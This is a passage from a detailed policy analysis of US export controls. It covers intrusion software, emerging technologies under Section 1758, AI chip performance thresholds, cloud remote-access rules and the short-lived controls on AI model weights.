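The interim final rule drew only 12 sets of comments, compared with almost 300 in 2015. Some commenters still considered the two definitions too narrow, because researchers also share information that is not strictly necessary for a repair, or that helps prevent future attacks. In the final rule, published in the Federal Register (2022), BIS declined to change the definitions. It again gave an assurance instead, though about a much smaller area, replying that many of the activities in question were not subject to the control anyway and promising to explain this in guidance.

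Critics also complained that exporters would have to check whether foreign researchers worked for a government before talking to them. BIS agreed that this would sometimes be necessary, but kept the requirement because governments could otherwise obtain the tools through intermediaries. The law firm Steptoe's *Cybersecurity Community Beware* also warned of continuing compliance duties and costs. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), who reviewed the debate after the revision, found that many problems with defining such tools remained. The exemptions solved the most urgent problem, reporting flaws for repair, but did not cover all security research.

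### Effects where the control came early

Authorities in Italy and Germany used the EU control to act against spyware companies. In 2016 Italy withdrew the general export licence of Hacking Team, a Milan firm, which then had to apply for permission for individual sales outside the EU. In May 2023 prosecutors in Munich charged four former FinFisher managers with selling surveillance software to Turkey without a licence. The contract dated from early 2015, about eight years before the charges, and the company had since become insolvent.

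These cases show that the entry could support enforcement, but to judge how many dissidents it protected, one would need to know how many sales the authorities refused, how many firms never applied, and whether the buyers went elsewhere. Israel, where the spyware company NSO Group is based, is not a Wassenaar member, although it applies the lists through its own law.

Two cases also suggest that the control did some of the harm researchers had predicted. In 2015 HP withdrew from a contest in Tokyo that paid researchers for demonstrating flaws so that manufacturers could repair them. The organiser blamed the difficulty of complying with Japan's version of the control. According to the personal blog RCE Security, a student felt unable to publish his dissertation in full because the definitions were unclear. Two cases are too few to show how common such effects were, and researchers who decide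 not to share something rarely leave a record.

### Repair and idle time

The 99 months from agreement to binding US control divide into four stages.

| Stage | Months | Public steps |
|---|---|---|
| December 2013 to May 2015 | 17½ | None until BIS published its proposal |
| May 2015 to December 2017 | 30½ | Comments, renegotiation, revised entry |
| December 2017 to October 2021 | 46½ | None until BIS published its interim final rule |
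| October 2021 to March 2022 | 4½ | Comments and a postponement from 19 January to 7 March |

Other Wassenaar changes give an idea of how long US implementation normally takes:

- about 6 months for the changes of December 2012, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2012 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2013)
- about 5½ months for those of December 2014, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015)
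- about 9½ months for those of December 2015, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016)

BIS issued the second of these rules on 21 May 2015, one day after it had merely proposed the older entry on intrusion software.

The 30½ months of comments and renegotiation can fairly be counted as time spent on repair, and they make up less than a third of the total. This stage could have been shorter, because Bratus and his co-authors had published their objection in July 2014, ten months before the BIS proposal. A change at the December 2014 or 2015 plenary would have saved two or three years. The first stage took at least eight months longer than an ordinary update, yet the proposal it produced still had the fault described in their objection.

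The wait after December 2017 is much harder to justify, because the members had settled the revised wording by then. If BIS had taken as long as it did for the slowest of the three ordinary updates, the rule would have appeared in autumn 2018. It appeared 37 months after that. Some of this time probably went into the licence exception, which was new and complicated, and the docket number suggests that BIS had opened a file on the rule by 2020. But nothing in the published rules explains a three-year gap, and BIS had no binding deadline.

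The wait probably mattered less for American companies than its length suggests. BIS noted in 2015 that its encryption controls already covered many of the products.

It is harder to say whether the renegotiation was necessary. BIS could have kept the international text and written generous national exceptions in 2015, as it did six years later. That would have brought the control into force sooner and spared most American researchers. But it would not have helped researchers in Europe or Japan, whose governments were applying the 2013 wording, and Google, with staff in many countries, had a strong argument for changing the common text. The best justification for the delay is therefore that it improved the entry for everyone, but this applies only to the time up to December 2017.

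A similar repair might take longer today. According to a column by the Japanese company Timewell, the European Commission's January 2024 white paper gave the difficulty of reaching consensus in bodies such as Wassenaar as a reason for acting alone. The United States and other members have increasingly used their own lists.

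## The US list of emerging technologies: a legal duty to list, with no deadline

In August 2018 the US Congress ordered the government to identify the new technologies most important to national security and to control their export. It set no deadline for finishing and did not define those technologies. That November BIS asked the public about 14 broad categories, including AI. The first AI entry followed in January 2020. It covered a single kind of software for analysing satellite and aerial images, and appears to have lapsed three years later.

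### What Section 1758 requires

The duty is in Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the text in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, the President must establish and lead a "regular, ongoing interagency process" to identify "emerging and foundational technologies". These must be essential to national security and not already covered by the main existing control lists. The departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State take part, and they must use classified as well as public information. They also have to consider:

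- how far other countries have developed the technology
- how a control would affect its development in the United States
- how well a control would limit its spread abroad

The process must include public notice and a period for comments. Once the process has identified a technology, the Commerce Secretary "shall establish appropriate controls". At a minimum, the Secretary must require a licence for exports to countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. The Secretary can start with an interim control, for example by telling one company that it needs a licence. The State Department must also propose that the relevant international body, such as Wassenaar, list the technology. If that body has not done so after three years, the US agency in charge may decide whether to keep the unilateral US control.

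The Act does not define "emerging" or "foundational" technology, and it gives no deadline for identifying one. Congress did set a deadline in the next section, which gives the Commerce Secretary 270 days to review licence rules for embargoed countries and put the results into effect. The duty to impose controls begins only after the process has identified a technology, so an administration that identifies none has no such duty. Until then, its main obligation is to report to Congress every 180 days.

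Lawyers nevertheless expected BIS to act. In *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018), the law firm Akin Gump told exporters that the Act "effectively requires" BIS to lead the process and add the resulting controls to its regulations.

### From 14 categories to one kind of software

BIS began in November 2018 with an advance notice, an optional step before a proposed rule. The notice named 45 sample technologies in its 14 categories, according to *Unfinished Business* (Rafaelof, 2021), a staff report for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The AI samples included neural networks, computer vision and speech processing. BIS asked how it could identify specific technologies within such fields and how controls would affect American leadership in them. It received 246 responses.

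No list followed. Congress had wanted an expert advisory committee to look five or ten years ahead and to meet at least every 120 days. The committee first met under its new mandate in May 2020, 21 months after the Act, and only twice more by June 2021.

In the meantime, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had published its entry on image analysis, *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020). This interim final rule took effect on 6 January 2020, the day it was published, and allowed two months for comments. Exporters needed a licence for every destination except Canada, unless the export was by or to the US government.

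The software had to be specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of AI model suited to images, to analyse geospatial imagery. It also had to do all of the following:

1. let the user mark objects such as vehicles or houses on screen, to collect examples of what to look for and what to ignore
2. even out differences in scale, colour and rotation among the examples of the wanted object
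3. train the network on both sets of examples
4. use the trained network to find the object in other images by matching its rotational pattern

Suppose an intelligence analyst wants to find a certain type of missile launcher. She marks several launchers in aerial photographs, along with some lorries that look similar. The program adjusts the pictures of the launchers, trains a network and then searches thousands of new photographs. The seller would need a US licence to supply that program to a foreign buyer. The entry would not cover the same program if it took typed commands and had no graphical interface. Nor would it cover a program built on transformers, a different type of network that researchers began to apply successfully to images later in 2020.

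The entry avoided the trouble that the intrusion software controls had caused researchers. It applied only to the software, not to the technology needed to develop it, according to Berkeley Lab's *Issuance of Export Control Regulations Related to a Type of Artificial Intelligence*, written for the laboratory's staff. Export Compliance Daily's *Recently Released Export Control Signals BIS Intent to Narrowly Control Emerging Tech* (2020) reported that the law firm Paul Hastings saw it as a sign of a "targeted and restrained approach".

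### Three years in a temporary category

BIS used a holding category called 0Y521, which it had created in 2012 for sensitive items that no existing entry covered. The Commerce Department can add an item if the Defense and State departments agree that the item may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy justifies control. The listing lapses after a year unless BIS moves the item to a permanent entry or extends the classification.

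BIS can grant two one-year extensions if the government has proposed the control to an international body. For any longer extension, the head of BIS must decide that it serves national security or foreign policy.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) explains both extensions. The United States had sent its proposal to Wassenaar within the first year, but the pandemic kept the members from dealing with it.

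| Date | What happened | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 6 January 2020 | Entry took effect for one year | Possible military or intelligence advantage, or foreign policy |
| 6 January 2021 | First extension | Wassenaar did not formally meet in 2020 |
| 6 January 2022 | Second extension | Wassenaar's limited talks in 2021 left too little time for the proposal |
| 6 January 2023 | End date of the second extension | No further extension in the BIS table |

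At the time of the second extension, Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Again Renews Temporary Export Control Classification on AI Software* (2022) reported that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was preparing to make the control permanent. There is no sign that it did. *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, BIS's official table of 0Y521 items, still lists 6 January 2023 as the date the software becomes "EAR99", which exporters can send to most destinations without a licence, unless BIS reclassifies the software or extends the control. The table's last amendment dates from January 2022, and a copy from June 2026 has the same text.

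The software therefore most likely came off the control list that day, although BIS does not seem to have announced it. The entry is still in the table, but this does not show that it still applies, because the table also includes an epoxy resin with an end date in November 2016.

BIS could have kept the control. Its own rules allowed a longer extension, and the Act gives an international body three years from the date of a proposal. The United States made its proposal after the entry took effect, so those three years ended later than the temporary classification did. BIS published no reason for letting the control lapse. It may have concluded that such software was by then widely available abroad, or it may not have finished the permanent entry.

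It is doubtful whether this was a Section 1758 listing, because the 2020 rule did not mention the section and only the 2022 extension called the controls "consistent with" it. The entry came with no published risk assessment, so its listing delay in the strict sense is unknown. It began to bind exporters 511 days after the Act was signed.

### The commission's criticism and the reply

Rafaelof's report in June 2021 concluded that the Commerce Department had "failed to carry out its responsibilities". BIS had described some June 2020 controls as its first on emerging technologies, but they covered 24 items connected with chemical and biological weapons and did not appear to match any of the 14 categories. Under the Act's statement of policy in the U.S. Code, the new work should be "in addition to" updating international lists. These controls came out of talks in international bodies, so they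 met only part of what Congress wanted.

Work on foundational technologies was even slower. BIS waited until August 2020 to publish a notice, which asked the public how to define the term and named no technologies. BIS received 54 comments and published nothing further before Rafaelof's report.

The missing list also affected foreign investment. CFIUS, a government committee, reviews foreign investments for security risks, and investors must notify it of certain deals involving listed technologies. Rafaelof cited an estimate that American AI start-ups raised just over $17 billion from abroad in 2019 and 2020. She argued that clear AI entries would probably have forced investors to report some of those deals. CFIUS could still act without a list. In May 2020, for example, it stopped a joint venture between Chinese investors and Ekso Bionics, a Californian maker of robotic suits.

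The report suggested that Congress could bring in the Commerce Department's inspector general or ask whether the department should run export controls at all, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. BIS's acting head, Jeremy Pelter, appeared at a hearing of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that September, according to the programme in the commission's *U.S.-China Relations in 2021* (2021). BIS changed its procedure the following May.

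From then on, BIS would call each technology a "Section 1758 technology" instead of classifying it as emerging or foundational. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary, BIS reasoned that the Act neither defines the two terms nor treats them differently, and that sorting technologies into them had sometimes delayed controls. BIS had therefore spent part of almost four years on a distinction that the Act did not require. Under the new label, it proposed controls on four marine toxins, which new methods had made easier to isolate and purify.

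### Quantum computers and the 2025 agenda

In September 2024 BIS imposed controls on quantum computers, some advanced chipmaking equipment and machines for 3D-printing metal parts. It matched them to controls that partner governments had adopted and did not wait for consensus at Wassenaar. The thresholds for quantum computers combine the number of working qubits (the basic units of such a machine) with their error rate. The quantum computer control came about 70 months after the notice of November 2018, which had included quantum technology among its categories.

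BIS's regulatory agenda for spring 2025 included a new proposal to update the Section 1758 controls. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* gave December 2025 as the target date. The agenda did not list the technologies the proposal would cover, and it remains unconfirmed whether BIS has published it. The agenda also showed brain-computer interfaces, another of the 2018 categories, still at the proposal stage almost seven years after the notice.

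### Neglect or unusable categories?

In a January 2024 report, Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, took the harsher view that Section 1758 had produced "zero foundational technology controls" and that BIS generally reacted only after a crisis. Former officials made similar criticisms. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former acting head of BIS, believed that the agency saw itself more as an export promotion agency than as a security regulator. BIS had stopped calling any technology foundational in 2022, which makes the count of zero less telling, but it had listed none as foundational in the four years before that either.

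In *AI Export Controls*, a student article in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Cremean (2025) defends the agencies, arguing that officials have imposed so few controls on AI software because many would be ineffective. The Act partly supports her argument, because it requires officials to consider foreign development and the likely effect of a control. Researchers in many countries develop machine learning and publish their methods, and US export rules don't cover published methods. A general control on machine learning would hardly slow its spread, but it would burden American companies.

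Writing an entry that is neither too broad nor too narrow is just as serious a problem. An entry for "software that trains a neural network" would cover spam filters, translation programs and thousands of students' coursework. BIS avoided this by adding conditions until the entry described something close to one product, but sellers could then get around the control by changing the interface. A drafter could try for something in between by setting a threshold or restricting buyers. BIS has used thresholds for AI chips and quantum computers, but in 2018 there was no accepted measure of how dangerous a machine-learning program was.

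This defence works for machine learning as a whole, but it does not explain why quantum computers took 70 months, why an advisory committee was inactive for 21 months, or why an AI entry seems to have lapsed without any announcement. BIS also did not need a finished list to publish its method for choosing technologies. Rafaelof thought publishing the method would help companies even without full definitions.

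Her review of the Act's other duties suggests that the missing deadline mattered:

| Duty under the 2018 Act | Deadline | Position in June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan to help smaller exporters | 11 December 2018 | Complete in September 2019 |
| First regular report to CFIUS | 9 February 2019 | Reports issued from 2019 |
| Report on help for businesses | 10 May 2019 | Issued in 2019 |
| Review of licence rules for embargoed countries | 10 May 2019 | Review during 2019 and 2020 |
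| Report on settling disputes between agencies | 15 June 2019, after an extension | Submitted in June 2019 |
| Identify emerging technologies | None | Partly done |
| Identify foundational technologies | None | Public comments only |

Rafaelof judged that nothing remained to be done on the five duties with deadlines, although BIS had finished at least one of them late. Comparing these duties with the duty to list, which has no deadline, is not quite fair, because a report is much easier to produce than a workable control. A deadline can also produce little more than paperwork. McCaul complained that the review of licence rules had "apparently achieved nothing", since it led to no new controls.

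An older list shows what might have happened if BIS had simply published its categories. In 1979 Congress told the Defense Department to draw up a Militarily Critical Technologies List, which was meant to guide export controls but did not bind exporters. The Government Accountability Office later judged the list to be of "questionable value". According to FreightWaves' article *GAO*, officials at Defense and Commerce found it too broad, hard to use and too old to help with control proposals or licence decisions. The Air Force told its staff not to use it.

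The Defense Department made the list it was required to make, but the list was of little use to the officials it was meant for. This supports Cremean's case against broad entries and weakens any criticism of BIS that treats the lack of a list as its only failure. The department was also supposed to update the list every four years but rarely did, partly because it depended on companies to volunteer their experts' time. Section 1758 likewise does not require companies to tell the government what they are developing. Officials can ask for comments, as they did in 2018, but a company with a sensitive new product has little reason to suggest that BIS control it.

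## AI chips: performance thresholds and the time needed to repair them

BIS put advanced AI chips on the control list in October 2022, about nine months after the first documented step. Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI developers use, soon offered Chinese customers a version that the list entry did not cover, and BIS took about a year to rewrite the entry. Chinese companies could also rent the controlled chips in data centres abroad, which the US government left largely unrestricted until November 2026.

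### A control before the comments

*Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 audit by the Government Accountability Office, traces the origin of the chip rule. BIS officials told the auditors that drafting began in spring 2022 and drew on information they had received that January from the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president. The government published no risk assessment with the rule, so the listing delay in the strict sense is unknown. Measured from January 2022, the delay was a little over nine months.

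BIS published its rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), on 7 October. Some parts applied that day. The new licence requirement for chips going to China, under which BIS would refuse most applications, took effect on 21 October.

BIS reads the Export Control Reform Act as allowing it to impose controls without proposing them first, so it could issue an interim final rule. To avoid the comment period that Section 1758 requires, BIS cited an "urgent need" to counter China's actions and listed the chips on grounds of regional stability instead.

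Imposing controls before taking comments probably saved up to about a year. BIS received 43 relevant sets of comments and answered those on chips in a revised rule, which took effect on 17 November 2023. If BIS had waited for the revised rule, controls would have started almost thirteen months later. This is an upper estimate, because BIS might have worked through the comments faster with no controls in place. BIS (2023) argued that even a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers.

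### How the A800 avoided the entry

Large AI models are too big to train on one chip. Developers connect thousands of chips, which constantly exchange intermediate results, so both the speed of each chip and the speed of the connections matter. The main test in the 2022 entry had two conditions, and a chip had to meet both:

- a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second or more to and from other chips, not counting ordinary working memory, as ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) sets out
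- a processing score of 4,800 or more

The score is the number of operations the chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of binary digits (bits) in each number it works with. According to Nvidia, the A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992, and it transfers 600 gigabytes per second, so it narrowly met both conditions.

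By early November 2022 Nvidia had a version of the A100 for China, the A800. It calculated as fast as the A100 but transferred only 400 gigabytes per second, so it did not meet the first condition and the entry did not apply. Nvidia later made a similar version of its newer and much faster H100, which it sold in China as the H800. BIS told GAO that companies had redesigned chips to perform slightly below the limits to avoid needing a licence.

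The slower connections between chips delay Chinese developers' work, because the chips sit idle for longer while data moves between them. Engineers can reduce this delay by arranging the work so that the chips exchange less data. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800 chips.

### Total processing performance and performance density

The October 2023 rule dropped the transfer rate. It kept the processing score under the name total processing performance (TPP) and added a second measure, performance density:

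TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

A data-centre chip now needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. The A800 has the same TPP as the A100, 4,992, which is enough on its own to require a licence. Its area is 826 square millimetres, so its density is 6.04, also above the 5.92 threshold. Export Compliance Daily reported that officials said the new test would cover both the A800 and the H800.

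The density measure is meant to catch smaller chips. If a designer divided the A800 into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, and an area of about 275 square millimetres. Its density would still be 6.04, so each chip would need a licence. BIS feared that without this test, Chinese companies could get round the control by "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips". Dividing the A800 into four would lower each chip's TPP to 1,248, which the entry does not cover, but the buyer would have to connect four times as many chips.

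The rule also created a lower tier, which included chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6. For some of these chips, an exporter could notify BIS of a planned sale and learn within 25 days whether it needed a licence. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, 32 below the 2,400 threshold.

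| Chip | Transfer rate (gigabytes per second) | TPP | Density | 2022 entry | 2023 entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| H800 | 400 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Not controlled | Not controlled |

The revised rule took effect about twelve months after the A800 appeared. Welch and Schneider (2024), in *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires*, judged that the revision was late but closed the major loopholes. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, the revised rule also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 countries to stop companies from sending chips to China through third countries.

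Whether the H20 exposed another loophole is a matter of judgement. The chip was designed to stay just below the threshold, and if the government is content with that, the threshold is working as intended. The Biden administration allowed its export. The Trump administration restricted it in spring 2025 and then assured Nvidia that it would approve the shipments, as Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* (2025) reported. Senator Todd Young, a Republican, thought that blocking the H20 could hand the market to Chinese chipmakers.

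### A correction in six weeks

BIS can correct an entry much faster. AI chips depend on high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that quickly feed data to the processor. BIS added this memory to the chip entry from 2 December 2024 (Squire Patton Boggs, *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*) and published the text in the Federal Register on 5 December as *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

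Six weeks later, on 16 January 2025, BIS amended and clarified that rule, including its definition of advanced memory chips. It made the changes in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), an interim final rule mainly about the checks that chip manufacturers must make on their customers. BIS probably moved quickly because it was adjusting wording it had just written and had another rule about to go out. The A800, by contrast, required a new way of measuring chips, and BIS consulted its technical advisory committees extensively before choosing one.

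But a fast correction did not make up for the late start. High-bandwidth memory was not controlled until almost 26 months after the first chip rule. Welch and Schneider called the late release "deeply harmful" and suggested that Chinese stockpiling might already have made the new rules partly obsolete.

### What industry objected to

Many companies disliked the procedure as much as the controls, and wanted BIS to consult them before a rule took effect. One commenter claimed that only a small group of specialists could understand the 2022 rule, and that smaller firms would either break it unknowingly or stop legitimate trade to be safe. Another wrote that BIS had not seemed ready to explain it. One complaint in GAO's audit was that two engineers could read the same provision in completely different ways.

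BIS replied that it had consulted its advisory committees beforehand, that security concerns required quick action, and that it had asked for comments afterwards because it expected some unintended effects. In response to those comments, for example, BIS simplified the calculation for chips in the 2023 rule and clarified that it had never meant to control internet routers. It also gave companies 30 days to prepare for most provisions, which it had not done in 2022.

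The objection about competition is harder to answer. Companies told the auditors that foreign manufacturers were replacing American parts to avoid US rules. If sales fall, American firms have less to spend on research, and the technological lead the controls are meant to protect may shrink. This problem comes from controlling goods that competitors abroad can also make, so better drafting would not solve it.

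Nvidia objected to a January 2025 rule that would have required licences for chip exports worldwide. Its vice president Ned Finkle said the rule would cover technology already found in ordinary gaming computers and do nothing to improve US security, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

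### Renting the chips

A company in China can train a model on chips that never enter the country. It can rent capacity in a Malaysian data centre, send its training data and program over the internet, and download the finished model.

For years BIS had advised that selling computing capacity fell outside the export rules, because the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Cloud providers had widely relied on this advice, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes. The 2022 chip controls therefore left remote access largely open.

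| Date | Official step | Months before the control took effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | BIS asks for comments on how to stop Chinese firms from using cloud services to get round the chip controls | 37 |
| May 2025 | BIS warns companies about data centres that train models for Chinese firms | 18 |
| January 2026 | The House of Representatives passes the Remote Access Security Act | 10 |
| 19 November 2026 | An interim final rule takes effect | 0 |

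Under the May 2025 warning, such training was only a sign that the customer might be working on weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A provider had to be careful but did not need a licence for ordinary commercial training.

The Remote Access Security Act would have given BIS explicit power over access through cloud services. The House passed it by a large majority (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it did not become law. BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the power, but then acted without the legislation.

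WilmerHale therefore doubts whether BIS has authority for every part of the new rule. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls". The control regulates the chips, not the rental service as such. If a data centre starts using its chips for a restricted customer, BIS treats the change as a transfer of the chips within the country, and a transfer needs a licence.

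BIS also argues that part of the gap never existed. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS states in the rule's preamble that an older control already applied where a Chinese company rented more than half of a data centre's computing power. Companies that had understood the older control differently "should submit a voluntary self disclosure". But the agency's request to Congress for more power is hard to explain if the existing text was as clear as BIS now says.

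### The limit of 12,000,000

Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to restricted companies. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in one of 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Aggregate TPP is the TPP of all the chips added together.

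Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar figure from TechCrunch, about 750. WilmerHale calls the limit notably low. The 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used for V3 total about 32 million TPP, well over twice the limit. With 760 H100s running at 40% of their maximum speed, a developer would need about a year to perform the 10²⁵ operations of a very large training run.

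The rule counts connected data centres as one, so sellers cannot avoid the limit by dividing capacity between them. It counts unconnected sites separately, so a Chinese company might rent 700 H100s from each of several independent providers. The company could hardly train one large model that way, but it could run many copies of a finished model, since the copies do not need to exchange data.

The exporter must find out who the data centre's customers are. If the data centre will not supply enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use. Data centres that were already serving restricted companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, is exempt if the exporter reports it.

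The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American companies are exempt there if their suppliers file monthly reports, according to National Law Review (2026). The rule repealed an unenforced control on model weights.

The government's reasons were similar to those it gave in 2022. BIS fears that foreign developers could use rented chips to train models that help with weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Holland & Knight expects a significant burden for companies throughout the supply chain, and immediate disruption for chip designers without existing BIS approval in countries such as Israel.

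### The split between agencies

BIS normally drafts export controls, but it announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. In *New rule aims to close loophole on chip exports*, Horsley (2026) described a struggle between the Commerce Department, whose job is largely to promote sales abroad, and the Treasury, which wanted a harder line on China. President Trump said of the two views that he "can't say either is wrong or right".

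The dispute had become public on 13 November, three days before BIS released the rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that his department, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had for months favoured restricting Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out computing power and had reportedly bought more than $4 billion worth of Nvidia chips. "Commerce has the pen," he said, according to Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned over an alleged affair with a Megaspeed executive whom US intelligence reportedly suspects of spying for China. China denies the spying allegation, and Megaspeed says it follows the rules.

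Much or all of the rule's text probably existed before the resignation, since officials are unlikely to have written such a long and technical rule in the few days that followed. The scandal then probably overcame the resistance to issuing it. If so, disagreement about whether to act took up much of the 37 months. Doubts about legal authority may also have contributed to the delay, although nobody had resolved them by November 2026.

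### Evidence of an effect

The 2022 rule stopped legal sales of the A100 and H100 to China, but the A800 and H800 offered the same calculating speed. The 2023 rule limited what China could legally buy more than the 2022 rule had. In November 2025, the best Nvidia chip on offer there was still the H20, according to Tom's Hardware's *Echoing Trump's sentiments, America's finance chief Bessent says the most advanced AI*. The H20's TPP is 85% lower than the H800's. TPP overstates the loss for companies that mainly run finished models, because that work depends heavily on memory speed, and the H20's memory is fast.

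Tom's Hardware also reported that newer Nvidia chips were reaching China through grey-market channels, so legal sales are only part of the supply. The Government Accountability Office did not assess whether the rules had achieved their aims, and stockpiles are hard for outsiders to count. There is good evidence that the 2023 revision changed which chips companies could sell, but much less evidence of how much computing power Chinese developers lost.

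The US government has since reopened part of the direct route. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the review of some chip exports to China in January. WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* reported, citing a congressional document, that by 11 May BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 chips in the same class as Nvidia's H200 to companies with Chinese ties. The H200 has about the same TPP as the H100, so the approved chips together have more than a thousand times the computing power at which the remote-access limit begins. The approvals are not completed sales, and Nvidia says it shipped only limited numbers and has stopped.

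Bessent said within days of the November rule that remote access "has been curtailed". It was too early to tell whether it had been, because the data centres already serving Chinese companies still had almost three months to apply for licences.

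## Model weights: an export control entry that was never enforced

A country that cannot buy advanced chips could still obtain models trained on them, because model weights are easy to copy and send abroad. To prevent this, BIS added the weights of the most advanced models to the export control list in January 2025, as entry 4E091. The entry was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which also required licences for advanced chips worldwide. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but a few days before then BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It removed the entry on 19 November 2026.

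### The assessments behind the entry

The entry's threshold, 10²⁶ training operations, came from President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023. The order required developers to tell the government when they trained a model above that threshold and to share their safety test results, but it did not restrict exports. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the order set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³.

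The order also required the Commerce Department to study open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, reported in July 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting them. It advised the government to keep monitoring the risks so that it could act later.

BIS cited two other documents on the dangers of advanced models in general, according to FR Tracker's copy of the rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). In its annual threat assessment of 5 February 2024, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, judged that AI models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction. It also expected them to support powerful cyberattacks and mass surveillance. On 26 April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security reached a similar conclusion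 about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, 343 days after the intelligence assessment. That assessment is a broad yearly survey of threats, so it is an early starting point. The interval is 262 days if counted from the Homeland Security report, which dealt specifically with AI and these weapons.

### What 4E091 covered

The entry applied to closed models, whose developers do not release the weights. According to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), it covered the weights of those trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), expected BIS to raise that threshold over time.

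BIS excluded all published weights and any closed model less powerful than the strongest open-weight model, even if training the closed model had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. A licence requirement would achieve little if foreign buyers could download a better model for free. The limit therefore rose whenever somebody published the weights of a stronger model, without BIS having to amend the entry. However, developers needed a way to tell which of two models was "less powerful", and training compute and performance tests can give different answers.

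The rule of thumb of 6 × weights × tokens shows how the entry worked for some invented models:

| Model | Training operations | Covered by 4E091? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, 1 trillion weights, 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Closed, 400 billion weights, 20 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10²⁵ | No, below the threshold |
| The trillion-weight model after its developer publishes the weights | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | No |
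| The trillion-weight model, still closed, after a rival publishes a stronger one | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | No |

Exporting the weights of a covered model required a licence for every destination. However, companies headquartered in the United States or 18 partner countries and territories could receive the weights without a licence in any country not under a US arms embargo, provided they stored them in a secure facility. BIS would normally refuse a licence for recipients from the rest of the world.

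AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the regulation, includes a note that kept weights produced abroad under control even after further training or compression into a smaller file. A developer therefore could not do what chemists had done with mephedrone and escape the entry with a small alteration.

Data-centre companies with a special BIS authorisation could adapt a covered model outside the partner countries if doing so used no more than 25% of the original training operations. For the trillion-weight model in the table, the allowance would be 3 × 10²⁵ operations, more than the research group Epoch AI's estimate of about 2 × 10²⁵ for the whole training of GPT-4.

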